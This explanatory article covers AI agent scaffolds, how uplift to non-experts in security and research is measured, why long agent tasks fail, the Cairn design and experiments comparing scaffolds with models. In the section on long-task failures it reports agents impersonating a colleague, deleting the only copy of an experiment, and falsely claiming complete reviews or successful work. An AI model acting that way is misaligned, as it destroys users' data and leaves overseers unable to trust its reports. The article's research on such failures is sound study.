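# How far AI agent scaffolds extend what non-experts can do in security and research

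## What an agent scaffold is and how help to non-experts is measured

An agent scaffold is software that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out a task in many steps. A language model, such as GPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, the model answers a person's question, and the person carries out whatever the answer recommends. A scaffold opens files, runs commands and searches the web when the model's output calls for it, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats until the task ends. An agent is a language model working towards a goal inside a scaffold. The best-known agents are general-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

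A chatbot can explain to a novice how to test a website for weaknesses or check a mathematical conjecture by computer. The novice must still carry out the instructions, notice what went wrong and describe the failure well enough to get useful advice. An agent can take over much of that work. How much it takes over, and how far an untrained person can use its results, may well differ between computer security, mathematics and laboratory science. Who counts as a non-expert also depends on the task, since a professional programmer is a novice in virology, and studies define the term differently.

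### The parts of a scaffold

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled definitions. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It grew out of a question that one of its writers posted after a research conference, having heard many conflicting explanations of the two words. The glossary defines them separately but notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. In that broad sense, a scaffold is everything in an agent except the model.

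The model does the reasoning. At each step it produces either an answer or a request for an action, but on its own it cannot carry out the action or remember anything from one call to the next. Tools are the actions that the scaffold can execute for the model, such as reading a file or running a program. The model requests them in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise.

A scaffold also gives the model a memory by keeping a running record of the task and sending it to the model again at every step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the scaffold has to shorten the record on long tasks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, instructions from early in a session can get lost when this happens. Many scaffolds also save notes to files that remain after the session ends, and some divide the work among several agents.

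A planning loop connects these parts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. If the model's output requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Planning can be simple. Codex includes a tool that the model uses to write a list of steps and update it as the work proceeds.

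The loop also needs a stopping rule. Codex stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool request. Researchers who test agents often add a limit. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ended each run of their own agents on a security exercise when the agent produced the solution, gave up or reached 50 steps.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide the scaffold differently in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, into six components. One is a verification and governance layer, which covers tests of the work, permission requests, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. They also distinguish agents from ordinary automation, because a fixed script does not change its behaviour when the results of its actions change.

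### One task through the loop

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a coding agent to find out why the March total in a sales workbook looks too low and fix it. The scaffold combines this request with its standing instructions and its list of tools, and sends them to the model. The model first outputs a request to open the workbook. The scaffold opens it, adds the contents to the record of the session, and calls the model again.

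The record now shows that the formula adds up rows 2 to 40, but the sales continue to row 43. The model outputs a correction to the formula. The scaffold applies it and recalculates, and the total rises from 18,200 to 19,100. To check this total, the model writes a short program that adds up the same sales independently. The scaffold runs the program, which returns 19,400. Because the totals differ by 300, the model searches for cells that aren't stored as numbers, and finds one sale stored as text, which the formula had skipped. After one more edit, the two totals agree. The model then writes a closing message to the shopkeeper, which ends the loop.

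Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. The second fault was found only because the result of the first repair went back to the model. A chatbot might have suggested both causes, but the shopkeeper would have had to work out which applied, and might well have stopped after the first.

### Where expertise may still be needed

The shopkeeper's first contribution was to set the goal, after noticing that the total looked low. The equivalent in mathematics is knowing which open problem is worth attempting, and in security it is knowing which part of a large system is worth examining. An agent can propose goals too, but a person without training has little basis for choosing among them.

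Someone must also set up the tool. For a spreadsheet task, this means installing a program and pointing it at a folder. Other tasks may require specialist software, paid access to a strong model, or decisions about which actions the agent may take without asking. The developer of a finished product has already made most of these choices, but anyone who assembles a scaffold from parts must make them.

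The user can steer the agent while it works. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they can interrupt at any point, and advises them to give context and direction, as they would to a capable colleague, without dictating the details. That is encouraging for novices, because they don't have to specify commands or file names. But they still need some idea of where the work should go, and a person new to a field will struggle to tell whether an unexpected approach is promising or won't work.

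The last step is judging the result. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the basic loop as ending when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, after which the user takes over. That judgement can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which might report a booking when the airline's database contains no reservation. A verifier is a check, by a program or a person, of whether the task was actually completed.

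A verifier also changes what repeated attempts are worth. Take an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of attempts at some task, and run it three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three succeed is about 42 per cent, and the chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent. A user with a verifier can pick out the good attempt and gets something close to the 98. A novice without one has three confident closing messages and no way to choose, and is back at 75. (Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain from repetition is usually smaller than this.)

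### Three questions and the studies that answer them

Discussions of AI and non-experts often fail to distinguish between what an agent can do alone, what a person achieves with it, and what people do with it in practice.

Tests of agents show what an agent can do on its own. Researchers give it a set of tasks, let it run, and grade the outcomes. Such a test measures the model and scaffold together, so a model's score means little unless the scaffold is known. In computer security, many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Each challenge usually tests one skill.

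A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network where an attack can run through many stages without harming anyone. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency, calls it a safe and legal environment for gaining practical skills and testing products. Attacks are still easier on a range than on a real network. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, comes closer to real conditions. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* says that it often involves real attacks on real systems and data.

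Researchers use randomised trials to measure what people achieve with an agent. They randomly assign people to work with or without the AI tool, then compare how the groups do. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups, such as talent or motivation. For example, the AI Security Institute used a randomised trial to estimate how much AI adds to people's productivity on ordinary work tasks that required no specialist knowledge.

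Evidence of real-world use comes from usage logs, accounts that AI companies have closed, and investigations of incidents. These records show people's actual motives and targets, which no laboratory study can, but they lack a comparison group. A log may show that a criminal used an agent in a break-in, but not whether they would have succeeded without it.

None of these answers can substitute for another. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise safety testing for relying heavily on models in isolation. They add that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, tends to stop once the output appears, without establishing whether anybody could use it. They propose that studies compare people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Suppose 20 per cent of novices complete a task unaided, an agent alone completes it 60 per cent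 of the time, and 45 per cent of novices succeed with the agent. The agent has more than doubled the novices' success rate, but the novices have also lowered the agent's, perhaps by interrupting it or misreading its output. A study with only two of the three conditions would miss at least one of these effects.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve on a task with an AI tool and what they achieve without it. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the tool and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. It can also be expressed as the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.5 here. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. The two forms can give very different impressions, as some invented results show.

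| Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 1 point | 1.5 |
| 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 10 points | 1.1 |
| 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5 points | undefined |

The last row is hard to interpret, and it worries people most because it describes novices who could do nothing before. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in such a case and read it as a sign of a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. But a count of zero doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent if none of 100 people succeed, or about 26 per cent if none of ten do. A ratio is therefore of little use unless the two rates behind it are also reported.

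Chance also blurs results in the middle of the scale. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point difference (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) runs from about minus 2 to plus 22 points, so the tool may have had no effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group. Few trials have been that large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts about 16 such studies, whose median size was 110 participants in total. A trial may need fewer people if it gives each person several tasks or measures quality on a finer scale. Even so, "no significant difference" in a small trial is poor evidence that a tool gives no help.

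Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a p-value below 0.005 for claims of new effects, a tenth of the usual 0.05, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual threshold and want samples large enough that a study is unlikely to miss a real effect, because overlooking a dangerous capability does more harm than a false alarm. Their argument is the better one for tasks with catastrophic potential, though it is much less persuasive for office productivity.

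The term "uplift" is also used inconsistently. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and therefore hard to measure. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, some organisations apply "uplift" to any gain in human performance and others only to help in causing serious harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Uplift can also be negative, and Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some trials find no gain.

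Even a well-run trial measures only a specific comparison. Unaided participants are harder to outperform if they are allowed to search the web, and some may secretly use a chatbot. The developer may also update the model during the trial. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also pointed out that participants differ in how well they can use AI, a skill that is itself changing. The guidelines therefore recommend stating a result together with its limits. An invented example might read: with two hours' access to a named coding agent, 30 per cent of adults with no accounting training repaired a faulty workbook, compared with 20 per cent of those using web search alone. Claims about another model, a different scaffold or a harder workbook would need separate evidence.

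## How a scaffold keeps a long task on course

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, and one mistake can spoil every later step that depends on it. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any error makes the task fail, it will finish a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20), so an agent that looks dependable in a short demonstration would fail most tasks of that length.

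Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) express the same reasoning as a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If *p* is the chance that a single step succeeds, the whole task's chance of success falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It falls to one half after about 14 steps when each step is 95 per cent reliable, after 69 steps at 99 per cent, and after nearly 700 at 99.9 per cent.

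A scaffold can achieve this kind of gain without a better model. Suppose it checks every step perfectly and allows one retry, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time however the first attempt failed. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens one time in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). The chance that all 20 steps succeed is then about 95 per cent.

### Why real checks and retries fall short

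In practice, checks miss errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the first mistake in agents' runs, then asked six leading models to find it. The best score was 26.8 per cent on software engineering and 32.3 per cent on computer use. Every model was also biased towards either flagging good runs or passing bad ones.

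Retries aren't independent either, partly because the first mistake stays in the record that the model works from. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. For computer use the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Numbers of roughly this size remove most of the protection in the 20-step example:

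| Check | Retry | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36% |
| Catches every error | Succeeds 95% of the time | 95% |
| Catches every error | Succeeds 40% of the time | 54% |
| Catches a third of errors | Succeeds 95% of the time | 50% |
| Catches a third of errors | Succeeds 40% of the time | 41% |

(This is only an illustration. A retry is not the same as a next step, and finding the first mistake in a whole run is harder than checking one step.)

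Errors cluster partly because models imitate their own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with an assigned number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in earlier turns, later answers got worse. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, so the problem is probably smaller in newer models. Errors may also cluster because some stretches of a task are hard.

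The simple formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can recover from mistakes. After a first mistake, the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' data still completed 72 per cent of their tasks, while the computer-use agents completed 19 per cent. The software agents rarely caught their own errors and instead learned of them from a failing test or an error message. Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than on the scaffold. That counts against expecting scaffold design to solve the problem, but the comparison between scaffolds is weak because they did not all run the same tasks.

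### What goes wrong on long tasks

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study that classifies agent failures, lists such loops alongside stopping too early and failing to stop.

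Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs from public collections. The typical fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate because a language model annotated the runs. A text search also found a fault in one system's scaffold. In 26 of 58 runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

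Lost context is a common complaint. Deng, Liu and colleagues found in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) that accuracy fell from 94 to 61 per cent as the context window filled from 40 to 80 per cent. Some models also end a task early as the window fills. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and saw it strongly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Drift from the goal is harder to spot because each step can look reasonable. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes it as a loss of coherence, in which an agent's actions no longer fit a single picture of the goal and the plan. For example, in one run collected by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as a success, although that directory held the only copy of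 a long-running experiment.

For a novice, the most serious failure is probably a false report of success, because the final message may be the only part of the work they can follow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though all the files would have fitted in its context window and reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

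Reports from ordinary work have the same weakness. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. They also collected cases in which a user knew enough to challenge a claim and the agent then admitted the fault. Most of those claims overstated success, and users had to send an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out each case.

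### Remedies

Most published remedies move some of the work out of a single, ever-growing session. The simplest is to keep records outside the model. In an early scaffold for long programming jobs, Anthropic cleared the context window between sessions and had each agent leave a progress file for the next. A fresh agent starts without the clutter of earlier sessions but depends on the quality of the file. Guo and colleagues point out that supplying the right information does not reveal drift, so the scaffold must also test intermediate results.

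Saved records are less useful when the plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

Another remedy is to separate planning from execution. An Anthropic engineer gave a single agent and a scaffold of three agents the same one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games. In the scaffold, a planner turned the sentence into a specification with 16 features, a builder worked through it, and an evaluator tried out the result as a user would. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The scaffold's program worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much to produce.

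The evaluator needed a lot of human help. At first it would identify a real problem, then judge it unimportant and approve the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its instructions. A novice who uses the finished scaffold benefits from these corrections but probably couldn't have made them.

Agents working in parallel can cover more of a task, but they need coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that one type of multi-agent system took 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. Smyth and colleagues tested whether helpers made reviews more honest. Requiring agents to delegate part of the reading increased the number of files covered, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

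A scaffold can also check finished runs and choose among them. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on their annotations and used it to pick the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on a set of computer tasks, and by two to three percentage points on sets of software and biology tasks.

When no verifier exists, a scaffold can use voting instead. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The scaffold asked fresh agents for each move and accepted an answer once it led every other by a set number of votes. It completed the puzzle without an error. If each vote is right 95 per cent of the time and the votes are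 independent, a required lead of three votes gives about one wrong move in 7,000, and a lead of six gives about one in 47 million.

That result depends on conditions that research and security work rarely meet. The designers defined the steps in advance, and the right answer at each step had to be more likely than any wrong one. They also discarded badly formed outputs to reduce the chance that several votes shared the same mistake.

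Remedies can also go out of date. Anthropic dropped the context resets when Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes more generally that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do.

### Cairn's shared board

Cairn is a scaffold that combines outside records, separate planning and parallel workers. *CAIRN* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a general method for problems with a clear goal but no known route to it, and applies the same design to mathematics and security. There is an open-source version, whose users have included criminals.

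The scaffold is built around a shared board with two kinds of entry, facts and intents. Facts are findings that agents have reported, including failed attempts. Intents are investigations to carry out next, and each one cites the facts that prompted it. An agent called the reasoner reads the board and proposes intents. An ordinary program assigns each intent to another agent, called a worker, which investigates and posts its findings. Several workers can run at once. Each starts a fresh session with a copy of the board, so the session doesn't have to include the whole history of the task.

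Suppose the task is to find a three-digit square number that is divisible by 7 and whose digits add up to 16. The board might develop like this:

| Entry | Content | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Intent A | List the three-digit squares whose digits add up to 16 | The task |
| Intent B | List the three-digit squares divisible by 7 | The task |
| Intent C | Test every three-digit multiple of 7 in turn | The task |
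| Fact 1 | 169, 484, 529 and 961 | Intent A |
| Fact 2 | 196, 441 and 784 | Intent B |
| Intent D | The lists share no number, so add up the digits in Fact 2 again | Facts 1 and 2 |
| Fact 3 | 196 meets every condition; Fact 1 left it out | Intent D |

Three workers start at the same time. Once Fact 2 appears, the reasoner can drop Intent C, which would require testing 128 numbers. Fact 1 contains an error, but a list next to it contradicts the error and prompts another check. Fact 1 stays on the board after the correction, so a person can later see how the search proceeded.

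The board doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the first worker had also included 441 by mistake, the two lists would have matched but both been wrong. Cairn's software checks that each intent cites existing facts, but the agents have to judge whether those facts are true. The final answer still needs an independent verifier.

### What the tests of Cairn found

Xu and colleagues compared Cairn with a single agent that used the same model, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the same basic tools. Cairn could run up to six sessions at once. The mathematics test used the twelve public sample problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest problems can take specialists days. The security test used 40 CTFs from the Cybench benchmark. Both systems had five hours per task and could try again after a wrong answer. The table gives average times and token counts. Tokens are the units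 of text in which providers measure model use.

| Test | Time, single agent | Time, Cairn | Tokens, single agent | Tokens, Cairn | Cairn faster on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 53.2 min | 27.5 min | 2.8 million | 13.4 million | 8 of 12 |
| Cybench | 7.3 min | 8.5 min | 0.8 million | 3.2 million | 10 of 40 |

Cairn took half as long as the single agent on the mathematics tasks but used almost five times as many tokens, and it was slightly slower on the security tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. Across both benchmarks, the single agent used at least a million tokens on 17 tasks, and Cairn was faster on 13 of them. On the easiest tasks, Cairn was slower and used nearly 15 times as many tokens on average. They put the break-even point at about 1.24 million tokens.

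That explanation is plausible, but the analysis probably exaggerates the effect. It defines a hard task as one on which the single agent used many tokens. On some of those tasks the single agent will just have had a bad run, and Cairn would look good by comparison whether or not the task was hard. The risk is greatest for Cybench, where each system had one run per task. FrontierMath provides better evidence because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, graded the problems' difficulty beforehand, and Cairn was faster on all five problems in the top two grades.

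The comparison also doesn't show how much the board itself helped, because it tested Cairn's several workers against a single agent and not against a group of agents working in parallel without a board. On one hard problem, Cairn took 97 minutes with one session at a time, 74 with three and 27 with six. These were single runs, but they suggest that much of the speed came from working in parallel.

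Neither test involved mathematical proof. The FrontierMath grader checks only the final value, so a right answer with a faulty derivation would pass. The experiments didn't include penetration testing either. Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that a system built on Cairn's design was the only one to solve every task in the second Tencent Cloud Intelligent Penetration Hackathon, and that it achieved a leading result on TSecBench, a public security benchmark. The competition result suggests that the design can work well in security, but there was no comparison using the same model. Two of the paper's authors work at the Tencent laboratory that published the results.

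### Judging how hard a task is

Deng and colleagues trace failures on long tasks to a problem that Cairn's board does not directly address. They read 200 failed attempts by five penetration-testing scaffolds. In 42 per cent, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58 per cent, it had what it needed but did not stay on course. Some agents lost earlier findings, some committed too soon to one line of attack, and others kept gathering information without acting on it. Better tools would have fixed 68 per cent of the failures on tasks of one to three steps, but only 21 per cent on tasks of five to ten steps.

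Deng and colleagues argue that agents lose their way because they cannot tell how hard a path is while they are on it. An agent that doesn't know whether success is three steps away or thirty has no good basis for deciding whether to give up. The researchers added a running estimate of difficulty, based on the steps that seemed to remain, the strength of the evidence, the room left in the context window and the record of past attempts. The estimates of remaining steps were off by about four on average, though they ranked paths fairly well. With this addition, the rate of failures from losing the way fell from 58 to 27 per cent. That supports their explanation, but the remaining failures are a lot to leave unexplained by what they call the root cause.

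Both papers deal with lost context by keeping findings outside the model, but they handle dead ends differently. Cairn tries several paths and drops those that new facts undermine, which reduces the need to predict which one will work. This makes sense when an answer is worth millions of tokens, but it is wasteful on easy tasks. The break-even point is of little help in advance because it depends on how many tokens a single agent would have used. Somebody still has to guess whether a task is hard enough to justify the extra tokens. Deng and colleagues observe that human testers make such guesses from experience, which a novice doesn't have.

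## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

If an agent's performance depended mostly on its scaffold, people who can build good scaffolds would keep a large advantage, but if it depended mostly on the model, anyone with access to a strong model could get most of the benefit from a scaffold somebody else wrote. Published scores rarely show which matters more, because developers tend to test their own models in scaffolds they choose.

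Researchers can separate the two influences by crossing every model with every scaffold and giving each pair the same tasks. These invented results show how such a design works:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 50% |
| Newer model | 70% | 74% |

Reading across the rows, moving from scaffold A to scaffold B adds 20 percentage points for the older model and 4 for the newer one. The columns show that replacing the older model with the newer one adds 40 points in scaffold A and 24 in scaffold B. Someone who saw only the older model in scaffold B and the newer model in scaffold A would put the model's improvement at 20 points, because the scaffold changed too. Testing whether scaffolds matter less as models improve requires comparing the scaffold's effect between rows, which takes at least two models and two scaffolds. The tools and time limits should also match,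 and each combination of model and scaffold should attempt each task several times, because agents' results vary from run to run.

### Wide gaps with older models

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the bug counts as fixed if the code then passes hidden tests. Guo and colleagues collected published results for two models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent across six scaffolds, and GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent across three. GPT-4o did best in a scaffold that runs a fixed sequence of steps instead of an open-ended loop.

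The 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably too wide, because the lowest score almost certainly belongs to an earlier version of the model. That result is dated June 2024, while the notes to the table refer to a version from October 2024. The other five scaffolds range from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found wide gaps when comparing five open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 bug reports from a related benchmark. The best scaffold solved 147 and the others between 102 and 119. Together they solved 184, but only 52 of those were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that a scaffold changes which problems a model can solve, since the best one missed 37 that the same model solved with other scaffolds. Some of those 37 may reflect luck, though, because a single scaffold run five times would also solve more problems in total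 than in any one run.

### Narrow gaps on the same benchmark

Guo and colleagues' table also includes the later models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in open scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6 per cent in OpenHands, a far larger one with its own file editor and web browser. The difference is only four bugs out of 500. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold. Opus 4 scored 73.2 per cent in an open scaffold.

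The mini-SWE-agent run in this near tie used extended reasoning. With a medium reasoning setting, the same model and scaffold scored 74.4 per cent, so the reasoning setting changed the score three times as much as the choice between the two scaffolds did. The gap between scaffolds is wider for Opus 4, which scored 67.6 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and 73.2 per cent in another scaffold, a version of SWE-agent with added tools.

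The main case that the scaffold's contribution shrinks with each generation of models comes from *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026). They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined eight scaffolds with 14 models, and nearly all attempted all 500 tasks. They report that the gap between scaffolds on the same model fell from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

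The three figures don't form a consistent series. The first compares scores of 33.6 and 53.0 per cent, which also appear in Guo and colleagues' table, so it has the same problem with model versions. The second compares SWE-agent, at 66.6 per cent, with OpenHands, at 70.4. Another scaffold, from EPAM, reached 76.8 per cent with the same model. Including it would widen the gap to 10.2 points. The third figure compares OpenHands with a scaffold from Sonar. Each agent also ran only once per task.

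Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents with the same model but different scaffolds increasingly succeed and fail on the same tasks, with agreement rising from 71 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 93 per cent with Opus 4.5. Higher success rates explain most of this rise, because two agents that succeed more often will also agree more often. If successes fell on tasks at random, agreement would still have risen from about 49 to 67 per cent.

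Their evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold is much stronger. Within SWE-agent, replacing Claude 3 Opus with Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score by 51.5 points, from 15.1 to 66.6 per cent. No change of scaffold in their data had an effect nearly that large.

The benchmark may also narrow the gaps between scores. All 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks, and the best agents solved about 79 per cent. When strong agents are all close to the same limit, their scores will converge whether or not scaffolds have become less important.

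### A controlled comparison on general tasks

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested every combination of three scaffolds and five models, whereas leaderboards include only what people choose to submit. He registered his predictions in advance. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, and its questions may require searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. The experiment used 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question.

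The first scaffold was a basic agent loop called ReAct. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the rater could send an answer back for more work. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out in a fresh session. The table gives accuracy on the harder of the two levels, leaving out runs that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. The last column gives the difference between the second and third scaffolds, calculated from the published counts.

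| Model | Basic loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap of all, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier questions, the prediction held for the Anthropic models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

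The 28-point gap excludes runs ended by the software fault, which stopped about a sixth to a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds and none in the basic loop. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. Starace prefers the larger figure because the fault had nothing to do with the scaffold's quality. But the fault tended to occur after the software had removed older material from the context window, which suggests that the affected runs were long and perhaps that their questions were hard. Excluding these runs may overstate the planning scaffolds' advantage, so the true gap probably lies between the two figures.

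The scaffolds also had different tools. The basic loop had a web browser instead of the others' search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges this and names the two planning scaffolds as the clean comparison. Between those two, the gaps within the Anthropic family are 26, 3 and 1 points, which matches the predicted pattern. Gemini is an exception, at 11 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that strong models depend heavily on how a scaffold organises their work.

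It does suggest that tools can matter a lot, and a user who picks a scaffold gets its tools too. The basic loop made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions, compared with fewer than nine for each of the others, possibly because browsing page by page takes more calls than searching. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs. This may have exaggerated the value of a separate planning step, since a model in reasoning mode already does some planning.

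### One model with opposite results

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a shrinking effect. The benchmark consists of long projects, such as building a game through a series of increasingly demanding requests, with a second model playing the user and giving feedback. On ten of these projects, the researchers tested each of six models with three scaffolds: their own and the agent-building kits published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

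Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 per cent in the researchers' scaffold, 47.1 per cent in OpenAI's and 71.3 per cent in Anthropic's. It scored 20.5 percentage points higher in its maker's scaffold than in the researchers', a relative gain of 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's scaffold, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores in the three scaffolds were within one point of each other.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to a home advantage, in which a developer trains a model to suit its own tools. That is plausible, but Anthropic's scaffold may also have suited these projects better. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also did best in it, gaining 10.6 and 8.6 points, though Li and colleagues suggest that their developers may have trained them for that scaffold. The sample is also only ten projects, so if a model fails one completely in one scaffold and completes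 it in another, its average changes by 10 points.

Even so, Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds were within a point of each other. A general improvement in models can't explain both results, so the difference must come largely from the tasks and the scaffolds compared. Fixing one bug in existing code requires little more than reading files, editing them and running tests. The projects in AgencyBench take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average, which gives an agent many more chances to lose context and repeat mistakes.

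Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks carried out through typed commands, also count against a general decline. Guo and colleagues found 20 models that people had entered with at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points, and the gap was at least 10 points for 14 of the 20. These 14 included strong recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which ranged from 58.0 to 76.4 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranged from 59.4 to 80.2 per cent.

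Both models scored lowest with their maker's own scaffold (Claude Code for Opus and Gemini CLI for Gemini), so a maker's scaffold does not always give its model an advantage. The Terminal-Bench gaps are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because some entrants may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark and because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of entries.

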